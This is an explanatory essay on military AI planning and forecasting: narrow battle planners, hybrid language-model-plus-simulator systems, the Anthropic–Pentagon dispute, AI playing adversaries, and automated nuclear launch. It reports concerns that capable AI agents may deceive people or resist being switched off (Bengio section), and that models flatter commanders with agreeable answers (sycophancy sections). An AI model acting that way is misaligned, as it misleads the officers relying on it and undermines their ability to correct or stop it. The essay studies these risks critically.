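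Somebody has to decide what the score rewards. Suppose a plan earns 10 points for each target it destroys and loses 50 for each aircraft shot down. A plan that destroys eight targets and loses one aircraft scores 30, while a cautious plan that destroys five and loses none scores 50. If a lost aircraft takes off only 20 points, the riskier plan wins by 60 to 50, even though the physics is the same. Setting these values requires the kind of judgement that Goldfarb and Lindsay separate from prediction, and a badly chosen score would train the model to make bad plans. A commander could read the formula and dispute the values in it, which is one advantage over a language model.

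The finished system first combines sensor data into a picture of where everything is. It then gives the commander several options, each specifying what to attack, with which weapons and in what order. If a sensor breaks or an aircraft has to turn back, the system works out how to repair the plan. Smack says its main product, Omega, takes minutes to generate options and seconds to generate repairs. The company has worked with the Marine Corps on plans for the next one to three months, with the Air Force on plans for the next one to four days, and with the Navy on decisions during an operation.

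All of this involves recommending actions rather than forecasting events. Omega works out how to strike a set of targets, so it would be little help to someone asking whether a rival will attack this month. The company also uses experts' judgement to fill gaps in its physics because, according to Markoff, a fully detailed simulation of how weather and terrain affect sensors would take far too much computing. Smack can calculate flight times exactly, but its estimate of whether a radar would spot the aircraft on the way depends partly on what its experts believe.

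### Flattery and the need for a cloud connection

Pete Walker, a retired Navy commander at IntelliGenesis, told Defense One that large commercial models often give users the answer they want to hear. He thinks this is because their makers want to keep the conversation going. Training models on people's ratings may add to the problem, since people tend to like agreement. An officer who already believes an attack is coming might therefore get a fluent argument that it is. A planning system trained on simulated results would give a bad plan the same low score no matter which general proposed it.

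That is a good reason to be wary of asking a chatbot about enemy intentions, but the solution doesn't have to be a narrow system. Walker's own remedy is a language model that challenges the user's assumptions, for example with questions about what would follow if "A" were false. Purpose-built systems can also agree with their users, though less obviously. Many of the experts who correct Smack's scenarios are former Marines, so the model may learn assumptions shared by the Marine officers who use it.

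The companies also point out that the largest models run in data centres, which an enemy can bomb or cut off by jamming communications. Defense One mentions an Iranian attack on an Amazon data centre in Bahrain. Williams would accept a model that is 85 per cent as capable if it runs on the equipment troops have with them. This argument favours small models over large ones, but small general models can also run without a cloud connection, and Williams's companies are adapting models of that kind. The argument matters less for missile warning, because a warning centre that loses its link to the satellites has nothing to analyse, whatever software it uses.

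OpenAI presents the same limitation as a safeguard. Its national security lead, Katrina Mulligan, said that its Pentagon contract allows only cloud use, which keeps its models out of autonomous weapons because those need models that run on the weapon itself. A purpose-built system that works offline lacks that protection, so its owners would need another way to keep a person in control.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

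Armed forces that own their software outright need not worry about the supplier changing its mind. Companies selling purpose-built systems could make this argument much more easily after the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in early 2026.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, and said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare.

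In January, American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, reportedly with some help from Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that Anthropic afterwards called Palantir to ask whether the military had used its models. He described this as "a whoa moment" for Pentagon leaders, who realised how much they depended on one supplier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

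On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and on 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. Michael warned in a memorandum that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation.

Two courts have since considered that fear. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The deployed copy does not change, Anthropic cannot see what officers type into it, and the two restrictions existed only in the contract. The court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism.

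ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result, upholding a parallel designation made under a different law. The vote was 2–1. Anthropic had told the court it had no remote "kill switch". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on systems "that remain trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at sabotage and did not cover a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

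On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists it as still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, but the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude stands until it does.

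The two courts disagreed more about the law than about the technology. Michael's scenario in which Claude stops working mid-battle seems wrong, because a supplier cannot access a copy it does not control. The appeals court's concern is more realistic. A military that keeps its old copy will fall behind, and the supplier decides what the next version will do and the terms of sale.

Smack's customers would have the same problem. Markoff says that his military knowledge has been going out of date since he left the Marines in 2017, and that the company constantly needs new experts to keep its simulations current. If Smack went bankrupt or refused to renew a contract, its planner would also go out of date. Buyers can protect themselves by owning the model, the training data and the means to retrain it, which Jason Rathje of webAI calls "sovereignty". A government could also negotiate for this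 with a general model, or start from one that anyone can download.

The Pentagon has so far responded mostly by changing suppliers. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that officials were introducing "military-tuned" versions of other companies' most advanced models. According to a BBC story summarised in Korean by 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, the Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October, after missing an end-of-August target because so many systems contained it. Google, OpenAI and xAI have taken on more of the work. Smack also benefited. Markoff told Reuters that the dispute led to talks with the Marine Corps and the Navy, and that both pressed the company to speed up production. But its two prototype contracts are small compared with the agreement worth up to $200 million that Anthropic signed in 2025.

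### Systems that predict and systems that act

Another, more theoretical argument for limited systems comes from research on the safety of very capable AI. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early version of it in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). He distinguished a "tool", which calculates the highest-scoring action and shows it to a person, from an "agent", which calculates the same action and takes it. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which finds the fastest route but leaves the driver free to ignore it.

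The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues go further in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They worry that a capable system with a goal may pursue it by harmful means, such as deceiving people or preventing them from switching it off. They propose a "Scientist AI" with no goals for what happens in the world, so it would have no reason to steer people towards any particular outcome. One part would generate theories that might explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

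Omega counts as a tool by Karnofsky's definition, because a commander chooses among its options. It is not much like a Scientist AI, because its training rewards it for winning battles. A conflict forecaster such as VIEWS is closer, because it gets no reward for making violence more or less likely. The case for systems that only predict therefore supports narrow forecasters more than the battle planners that companies are now selling. The danger that worries Bengio is remote for a planner that can only arrange aircraft and missiles in a simulation, because it has no information about its own off switch.

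In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argues that a system that acts for itself will usually outperform one that has to wait for a person, because it can respond faster and can learn faster by choosing what to look at next. Branwen therefore expects competitors to be under pressure to let their tools act for themselves.

Smack's sales pitch shows how this could happen. The company promises better decisions "faster than our adversaries" and repairs to a plan within seconds. If an officer takes two minutes to check each repair, that check becomes the slowest step, and a commander who is losing aircraft may decide to approve repairs automatically. Gwern's prediction has come true for some weapons that defend ships against missiles, where people hardly have time to decide, but not for American missile warning systems, which have informed people for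 decades and still cannot launch anything. Governments can resist the pressure to automate when a mistake would be bad enough, but the design of the tool doesn't ensure that they will.

### "There is no training set for World War Three"

Markoff told reporters this in March 2026 as an argument for his own method. Great powers have never fought a full-scale war with today's weapons, so there are no past examples to train a model on. Felicis, one of Smack's investors, concludes that simulation is "the only viable path" for most military decisions.

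But the same lack of data makes it hard to know whether the simulation is right. Engineers can compare its flight times and fuel use with those of real aircraft, and they can use an exercise to test whether a plan's timing works. The enemy's decisions are harder to check. Winning every simulated battle shows that a model can beat the opponent its builders wrote, but a real opponent may not fight that way. RAND's programmers had the same difficulty with their simulated Soviet leaders in the 1980s.

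Smack's method of correcting its scenarios could make this worse. When experts remove whatever "would never happen", they remove mistakes in the simulation, but may also remove surprises that a clever enemy would try. Markoff seems aware of this, and says his staff argue about which parts of the experts' knowledge to accept and which are worth exploring "because the humans might have it wrong". A model that searches widely might find a move that no officer had thought of, but if the experts have to decide whether it is brilliant or an error in the simulation, the result still depends on their judgement.

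### Can a narrow system explain what it sees?

Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen, then both at the University of Leicester, think more data would not make narrow AI fit to command. The Daily Beast's *The Military’s Recruitment of AI Has Already Begun* summarises their 2023 paper on why there will never be an "AI major-general". They argue that command depends on abduction, which means reasoning from incomplete evidence to the explanation that best fits it, whereas narrow AI relies on induction, or generalising from past cases. They call war "undecidable" because no amount of computing will reveal the one correct move, and they expect a narrow system to be a "halfwit tactician" as well as a poor strategist.

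The Egyptian build-up before the war of October 1973 shows the difference between generalising from past cases and reasoning abductively. Egypt massed troops along the Suez Canal, as it had for earlier exercises that had not led to war, so generalising from those cases suggested another exercise. But the Soviet Union had also begun flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria, which was hard to explain unless a war was coming. A forecasting model with no input for Soviet families could not have taken the evacuation into account. Someone reasoning abductively could have asked what would explain both the troops and the flights.

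The ability to reason abductively doesn't guarantee the right answer. Israeli intelligence had people who could do it, and it still judged war unlikely until the last hours. Hunter and Bowen also rely too heavily on games such as chess, where both players can see the whole board. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) describes a program that beat professionals without seeing their cards, so hidden information is not a barrier in itself. However, poker has fixed rules, and players can't win by introducing something new to the game.

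Hunter and Bowen's argument does not count against every narrow system. They accept that software can do useful work where the rules are clear, as Aegis does when it coordinates a ship's sensors and interceptors against incoming missiles. Calculating when two missiles must launch to arrive together is a similar task. Working out why an enemy has moved its troops is different, and a narrow system can weigh only the explanations and evidence that its builders thought to include. Hunter and Bowen would give that work to people. Supporters of general language models think a model trained on a wide range of text could help, since it might at least be able to interpret signs such as a government flying families home.

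## The case for general language models joined to specialised tools

A general language model can use a report that Soviet families are flying home even if it has no input designed for that information. Much of the evidence in a crisis is of this kind, including leaders' speeches, embassy cables and analysts' comparisons of a government's behaviour with what it did last time. Nearly all of it is text, and a conflict forecaster such as VIEWS can use only the parts that somebody has already turned into numbers. A language model can read the original cable, the speech it mentions and a history of the previous crisis.

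Breadth also helps when the situation is new. If a country anchors a drilling platform in a neighbour's waters under naval escort, a forecasting program fitted to past fighting will probably have no input for it. A language model can relate the move to fishing disputes, the law of the sea and earlier uses of civilian ships as cover. The officer can then ask it what else could explain the platform and what to expect next week if the first explanation is right, which isn't possible with a program that only returns a probability for each square on a map.

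Supporters expect this advantage to grow. The builders of a narrow system have to collect new data and refit the system themselves, whereas a military that uses general models gets a better one whenever a laboratory releases it, and private investors pay most of the cost. The same model can also both advise a commander and play the enemy. Its main weakness is arithmetic and physics, so the more careful designs use other software for both.

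### Who already relies on general models

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the armed forces to become "AI-first" in the memorandum that set out the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy (Department of War, 2026). *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists the memorandum as one of three that the department issued on 9 January. Hegseth ordered seven projects. One, Agent Network, develops AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Another project, Ender's Foundry, speeds up work on simulations.

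A third project, GenAI.mil, gives commercial models to three million military and civilian staff. It had opened a month earlier with Google's Gemini, for tasks such as writing documents and doing research (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*). At first it could handle only unclassified material, but Hegseth wants it available at every level of classification.

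The strategy acts on the argument about steady improvement by requiring officials to arrange to field the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and to treat this as a main criterion when buying. Hegseth writes that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in law. Thorough testing seems hard to fit into this schedule. A command that needs two months to check a model against its own maps, plans and jargon could receive the next model before finishing.

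The CIA has gone further and used AI to produce at least one intelligence report without human writers, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). The short article also reports that the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, expects "AI co-workers" in all its analytic platforms within two years. It gives neither the subject of the report nor any measure of its quality, so it is evidence of the agency's confidence more than of the model's skill.

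Chinese military researchers find American general models useful for training their own systems. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that researchers had trained domestic defence systems on the outputs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

### How a hybrid system works

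In May 2025, staff at the US Army War College used Donovan, a generative AI system from the company Scale, in a week-long classified wargame. The language model had to do the calculations as well, and Wilcox and Pfaff (2025) report in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* that it guessed at movement times instead of working them out. It also reasoned poorly about geography, which made its movement tables even less reliable. These faults went unfixed because the contract had no money for fixing them. Wilcox and Pfaff conclude that an assistant that writes movement tables must be able to do the calculations.

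A hybrid system gives the sums to a program built for them. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which does research for the US military, has built one called GenWar Sim. Its calculating half is AFSIM, a simulation framework that American defence analysts already use to model weapons and battles. Suppose a planner wants to know whether two destroyers could keep four bombers out of range of a port. The work then goes roughly like this:

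1. The planner types the question in ordinary English.
2. The language model turns it into inputs that AFSIM accepts, such as the type and position of each ship, the bombers' speed and height, and the point at which the ships open fire.
3. AFSIM moves everything forward in time and calculates what each radar detects and which missiles hit.
4. The language model reports the outcome in a chat window.
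5. The planner changes something, perhaps the position of one destroyer, and runs it again.

Before GenWar, a human analyst did the second and fourth steps, writing code for each ship and aircraft and then studying the output. Johns Hopkins APL's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* (2025) reports that a language model can do this work, and that the team had a new scenario running in less than two weeks, whereas preparing a wargame can take months. Once a scenario exists, results arrive in about a minute, according to AFCEA's *Next-Gen Lab Uses Advanced AI and Wargaming To Evolve Warfighting Strategies*. Kelly Diaz, who manages the programme, told AFCEA that studies lasting three to twelve months work at "a much different level of detail". She sees GenWar as a way to give people in a wargame a better basis for debate than their own opinions.

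The same arrangement would work with a statistical model instead of the physics. An officer could ask about the risk of fighting on a border next month, and the language model could look up the VIEWS forecast and explain which past events it is based on. The forecast would come from a program whose track record people can check.

AFSIM can calculate whether a missile would reach a ship, but not whether a foreign leader would fire it. For that, APL has a second tool, GenWar TTX, in which language models play advisers and enemy leaders in discussion exercises with real officials. Johns Hopkins APL (2025) expects to run hundreds of these games in a few days and look for patterns. Kevin Mather, who leads the work, told AFCEA that how well a model can replicate an adversary is a "much harder question" than whether it can replicate American experts pretending to be the adversary, though that is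 hard too. NextGen Defense reports that APL is now adapting its tools to run on classified networks with secret data about rivals. This may make the enemy players better informed, but it won't show whether they decide as the real leaders would.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force has compared machine planners with people in experiments called DASH. Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy* that in the second experiment, software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and 30 times as many options as teams of people. The third, in Las Vegas in autumn 2025, also measured quality. Six companies and one Air Force team brought tools, and American, Canadian and British personnel worked on problems such as planning an air strike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting warship.

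*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that people took about 19 minutes to produce their options, of which 48 per cent were viable and tactically valid. The machines took less than a minute, and the best tool scored 97 per cent. The organisers saw no hallucinations.

Those figures somewhat overstate the machines' advantage because they compare the best of several tools with typical human performance. A fairer test would compare the best tool with the best person. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the experiment, also told Breaking Defense that he had chosen problems outside the participants' normal training and given them an hour. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents. People forgot material from these under pressure,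 while the best software retained it.

The company behind the winning tool had also prepared the data by hand, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance into a form its software could use. Builders of narrow systems do the same kind of work. The Air Force has not named the companies, but its account discusses language models as a possible source of errors, so some of the tools presumably contained one. Even so, the 97 per cent may owe as much to the preparation as to any general model. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating options is one of 13 steps in making a plan.

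### A language model plays Russia

Planners would like a machine opponent because good human ones are scarce. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game in November 2025 in which the National Security Institute at George Mason University tested whether an ordinary commercial model could fill that role. Fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries played the alliance, and ChatGPT 4.0, already an old model, played Russia. The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform near Svalbard, inside Norway's economic zone, with warships to guard it.

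The game lasted five turns. In each, the NATO players had half an hour to agree on a response by majority, and the model then produced a single Russian decision. Its instructions weighted each Russian institution, Putin's regime most heavily, and adjusted the weights slightly as events unfolded. For example, the defence ministry gained 0.1 if NATO used force. The instructions also penalised escalation, using the average of three risks: NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. Averaging can hide a serious danger, because a move that scored 0.9 out of 1 for NATO retaliation but 0.2 and 0.1 for the other two risks would have a penalty of only 0.4.

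The model played Russia well enough to cause real arguments among the attachés. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships to block the way, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, released staged footage of the boarding and began underwater operations that Russia could deny. Some attachés wanted to keep pressing, and others feared losing the public argument. They recognised the mixture of legal claims and deniable pressure from Russia's real behaviour.

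Four outside experts on Russia then reviewed the game and, like the attachés, found the opponent too reasonable. It never made a nuclear threat or tried to bypass the diplomats and deal with another leader, and it raised the pressure in steady steps whatever NATO did. One expert remarked that the Kremlin is not always logical and measured. Wolfe attributes the opponent's restraint partly to the escalation penalty and partly to the training text, which tends to produce sensible, consensus-style answers. The game can't show how aggressive the model would have been without the penalty. But an opponent calmer than the real one is dangerous for a planner to practise against, because moves that look safe in the game may not be safe in a real crisis.

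The model also got facts wrong. It based a "Scientific Safety Zone" on a 1974 maritime safety convention that has no such zones, and it offered Poland better terms for liquefied gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland. A gamemaster was checking its moves for obvious errors, but the Latvian attaché, not the gamemaster, caught the convention error during play.

Its explanations also gave little indication of why the model had preferred each move to the alternatives, describing only what the move would achieve. That weakens the claim that officers can question a language model's reasons, although the instructions had asked for only two or three sentences of rationale and no discussion of alternatives. Wolfe recommends asking for both, and adding a profile of the leader's temperament and tolerance for risk, though that profile would be a Western guess about Moscow, as RAND's Ivans were.

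### Exploring nuclear escalation

Some analysts want to use such opponents to study nuclear war. Leo Keay makes the case in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, written for RUSI, a British defence think tank. Keay gives a model a collection of military doctrine, historical cases and wargame lessons, makes it weigh escalation against restraint at each decision, and runs each scenario, such as a war over Taiwan in 2030, hundreds of times. In these runs, the simulated leaders tend to use nuclear weapons first when they are about to lose a regional war, well before their state is in danger of collapse.

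Keay reached a similar conclusion from exercises with people and sees each result as support for the other. The results are not fully independent, because the text the model drew on included lessons from wargames. The method may be more useful for finding routes to nuclear use that planners had overlooked, since these are worth knowing about even if nobody can say how likely they are. Keay describes the aim this way: "The goal is not prediction. It is exploration." Keay expects future teams of specialised models, with one mapping escalation, another estimating military effects and a third modelling the enemy's view, while people make the decisions.

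Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, asks for more. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, wants a model of Chinese decision-making, with profiles of individual leaders, that would give the likelihood of each Chinese response to an American strike. He invents an example in which the United States destroys a naval base on Hainan with conventional weapons:

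| Chinese response | Likelihood in Peters's example |
|---|---|
| Large conventional attacks on bases in Guam and Japan | 68% |
| None | 20% |
| Nuclear strike on the base in Guam | 10% |
| Nuclear strike on Hawaii | 2% |

Peters would never let the model choose the action, and he wants commanders to treat its percentages as one input among several. He knows of the King's College London study in which AI players used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated conflicts.

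The problem is that the percentages would only measure what the model does when it plays China. If a planner runs the simulation 100 times and China strikes Guam with a nuclear weapon in 10 of them, the figure could be off by about six points either way through chance alone. With 10,000 runs, that margin shrinks to about half a point, but the extra runs add no information about China, and a small change to the leader's profile might turn 10 per cent into 3 or 30. A commander who sees "10%" beside "68%" could easily forget this. Peters argues that if models predict an enemy's reactions better than people do, it would be irresponsible not to use them. That is fair, but his argument depends on how well language models forecast real events, and Keay's more modest use does not.

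### Invented facts

In 2026 Zhang Xianzhe, an engineer at the Chengdu institute that designed China's J-20 stealth fighter and the newer J-36, warned about hallucination in language models. The institute's engineers have good reason to want reliable intelligence software. The South China Morning Post reported on Zhang's paper in August, and MiGFlug's *The J-36’s Designers Have a Warning About AI* (2026) summarises the report. Zhang thinks language models are good at searching large amounts of data and analysing weapons, but they can also invent a foreign aircraft's length, speed, payload or combat radius, and give the wrong range or frequency band for a radar.

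Designers shape a stealth aircraft to avoid particular radars. If they have the wrong frequencies, they may build one that the enemy's radars can detect, and they might not find out until a war. SecurityLab (2026), a Russian news site, describes another danger from the Chengdu warning, which is that a model may report bases, units or troop movements that do not exist. If an analyst loads these into a simulation, it will calculate correctly, but from false data.

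Made-up facts from the language model directly threaten hybrid systems, but these systems also offer part of the remedy. The designers propose connecting the model to verified military databases, so that it looks up a radar's range instead of recalling it. The DASH organisers did something similar by giving the tools fixed data on missiles and jammers. This works for established facts, but a country's newest radar may not be in any database, and its range is the kind of figure a planner most needs and the model is most likely to make up. Having people check everything would take away much of the speed that made the model attractive, but skipping the check is risky. In spring 2026 American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's error, as Feng (2026) recounts in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*.

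### Answers shaped to please

China's armed forces also worry that models tend to agree with their users, even about plain errors. In June 2026 their newspaper, PLA Daily, called this a "severe threat". The newspaper was concerned that a model could confirm a choice the commander had already made and leave out the alternatives (Liu, 2026, *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*).

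Joining the model to a simulator only partly helps, because the language model still writes the inputs and the summary. If a general asks for confirmation that an attack will work, the model might assume good weather and a surprised enemy, then report the simulated victory without mentioning either assumption. Staff could check for this by asking twice, once as supporters of the plan and once as critics, and comparing the inputs. Since the plan is the same both times, any difference in the assumptions would come from the model's tendency to agree with the user, or at least from its sensitivity to wording.

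### Exact answers to the wrong question

An honest model can make a similar mistake when it turns a question in English into numbers. Suppose an officer asks whether an escort ship can reach a convoy 200 kilometres away before dark falls in six hours. The language model enters the ship's top speed of 40 kilometres an hour, and the simulator correctly returns five hours. But the officer wanted the escort to search for submarines on the way, and it must slow to 25 kilometres an hour to hear them. At that speed the trip takes eight hours, which would leave the convoy without its escort for two hours after dark.

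Such errors are harder to notice than Donovan's bad guesses because the answer comes from respectable physics. Johns Hopkins APL promises "traceable decision modeling" on its *GenWar Sim* page, and a trace of the run would show the speed that the model had entered. But someone has to read the trace and know that the speed is wrong. APL also advertises the tool to novices without deep knowledge of simulation, who are the least likely to do either. Mather describes a user who sees a result, thinks "that didn't quite look right", and tries again. This is a sensible habit for an experienced planner, but it catches only mistakes that look wrong. A system could do better by stating its main assumptions in plain English before it runs anything. In the convoy example, it would have been enough to tell the user that the model had assumed top speed throughout.

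### OpenAI's cloud-only safeguard

Another fear is that the armed forces will put general models inside weapons. To prevent this, OpenAI's contract lets the Pentagon use its model only through the cloud. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), this arrangement also lets the company run its own safety software alongside the model, including classifiers (programs that look for forbidden uses) that it can update. OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances also monitor the model's use.

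This gives OpenAI more continuing control than Anthropic had over its deployed copies of Claude, which is odd given the Pentagon's fear of supplier interference.

Limiting a model to cloud access makes it harder to use in autonomous weapons, but not impossible. A drone could take orders from a data centre by radio until the enemy jammed the signal. The contract also bars the model from independently directing such weapons, but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the current rules even if the government later relaxes them.

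Neither running a model in the cloud nor the contract restricts advice in the same way. A model in a data centre can read the cables, set up the simulation and recommend a strike. If an officer approves the strike after ten seconds' thought, a human has still made the decision.

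## Whether any machine should decide on nuclear use

Two American nuclear strategists, Lowther and McGiffin (2019), proposed in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that the United States consider a computer system that would detect a nuclear attack, choose a response and order it, with no officer involved. War on the Rocks, which published the article, ran a sequel in March 2024 titled "America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever". Very few scholars agree with them. Even Peters, who wants language models to imitate Chinese leaders, thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in a launch probably outweigh the benefits. But Lowther and McGiffin are right that there is too little time to respond to an attack, and people who reject their solution need another one.

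### The case for an American Dead Hand

In the 1950s, Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States. Missiles cut that to about 30 minutes from Soviet territory and 15 minutes from a submarine. Lowther and McGiffin think newer weapons will cut it further. They quote a RAND engineer who says a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at least five times the speed of sound, might hit its target six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles are slower but fly low and wind around radar, and a Russian firm sells a launcher disguised as a shipping container.

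Before the United States can fire back, its sensors have to detect the attack, the president has to decide, and the order has to reach the crews. Lowther and McGiffin estimate that the president would have at most six minutes to decide. If the first missiles also damage the communications network, they expect confusion and paralysis. An enemy that foresaw this might think it could attack without retaliation, and deterrence would fail.

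They suggest that the president choose responses in advance. The computer would then detect an attack, pick the matching response from the approved list, and send the order. This goes further than Perimeter, which waits for nuclear explosions on Russian soil and normally leaves the launch to an officer. The American system would act on its own assessment of weapons still in flight.

The system would also be purpose-built. Lowther and McGiffin think a general system that learns would be much harder to design than a narrow one, because it could not practise nuclear wars as AlphaGo Zero practised Go.

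They are less committed to the idea than their title suggests. They write that AI might ease the time problem "to a small degree", and they list three alternatives: forces that can survive a first strike, a policy of attacking first when intelligence shows an attack is coming, and stationing fast missiles close to Russia and China to push them towards arms control. They mainly argue that the current plan, which replaces old weapons with new ones of the same kind, does not address the loss of time.

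### A faster decision does not help with late detection

The six-minute figure applies only to a missile fired from nearby. At five times the speed of sound, a missile covers roughly 550 kilometres in six minutes, so an enemy would have to launch it from a ship or submarine near the American coast. It could reach Washington from there, but the American missile silos are farther inland, so the weapon threatens the people who give the launch order more than the missiles in the silos.

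Hypersonic glide vehicles, which are launched on a large rocket and then steer through the atmosphere, have the range to reach the silos. But AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) notes that they are not much faster than ordinary intercontinental missiles. They give the defender less warning by manoeuvring around sensors. The article estimates that this could cut the time to decide from 15–30 minutes to less than ten.

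Lowther and McGiffin are therefore right that leaders may have less time. But automating the decision doesn't make detection any earlier. If radar first picks up a weapon four minutes from its target, the computer and the president both have four minutes. The computer can decide faster, but it may be acting on one sensor's reading before a second sensor could show that the first was wrong. If a stealthy cruise missile gets past every sensor, the computer has nothing to respond to.

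### Submarines can wait

A president has to decide within minutes only if the country would lose its ability to retaliate by waiting. Missiles in silos may be lost this way, because an enemy knows where they are. Submarines at sea are very hard to find, so they can still fire their missiles hours or days later, when nobody doubts that an attack took place.

When Lowther and McGiffin consider forces that could survive a first strike, they discuss missiles on trucks and trains, and mention American submarines only as a place to put more cruise missiles. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, argue that strengthening such retaliatory forces is a safer response to hypersonic weapons than "gambling humanity's future on an algorithm".

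Lowther and McGiffin object that waiting means accepting the deaths of many Americans in the first strike. But firing back at once would not save those people, because the missiles that would kill them would already be in the air. At best it might destroy missiles the enemy had kept in reserve. A Dead Hand could save lives only by deterring the attack, and submarines deter attacks too.

Their other objection is stronger. An attack could kill the country's leaders and cut the links to its submarines, so that no valid order to retaliate reaches them. But people can handle this problem too, as America's airborne officers did in the Cold War. A country with few submarines, or one whose rivals learned to track them, would have more reason to want a Dead Hand.

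### How rarely it would have to fail

A Dead Hand makes retaliation more certain after a real attack, but it could also "retaliate" for an attack that never happened. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a surprise attack is one in 1,000 each year and a Dead Hand would halve it. It would then prevent one nuclear war every 2,000 years on average. If it started a war by mistake more often than that, the country would be worse off with it.

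To be 95 per cent confident that the system fails less than once in 2,000 years, engineers would have to watch it run for about 6,000 years without a false launch. Testing it with simulated alarms would be faster, but those would include only the faults and enemy tricks that somebody had thought of.

A Dead Hand also has to be more reliable as other forces improve. If submarines have already cut the chance of a surprise attack to one in 100,000 a year, a Dead Hand that halves it would prevent one war in 200,000 years, and would have to be a hundred times more reliable to be worth having. O'Brien (2019) concluded in *Whither Skynet?*, a reply published within a month, that an American Dead Hand should remain "a dead issue".

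### Automated threats in survey experiments

A government could use an automatic launch system for blackmail as well as retaliation. An enemy may doubt that a person would carry out a suicidal threat, but not that a machine would, which is also the reasoning in *Dr. Strangelove*. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) quote the political scientist Dan Reiter's version of this argument: "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

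They tested the idea on people in Britain. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version Putin would make the final decision, while in the other he has announced that an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning sensors detect NATO missiles or aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence have confirmed the order.

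The researchers ran the experiment three times. The second version dropped a sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision, because it might have exaggerated the effect. The third used the milder wording with members of parliament and showed each one both scenarios because there were so few of them.

| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | 117 members of parliament, October 2024 |
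|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance that Russia would carry it out | Up 12.3 points | Up | No change, at about 39% |
| Willingness to back down | Up | No significant change | Up about 9 points |
| Expected chance of an accidental launch | Up more than 13 points | Up | No significant change |

In the first experiment, 20 per cent of people strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 per cent when it was not. But support for defending Estonia was above 40 per cent in both groups. An earlier version of the paper, *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), reports that explicit threats of either kind worked better than vague ones.

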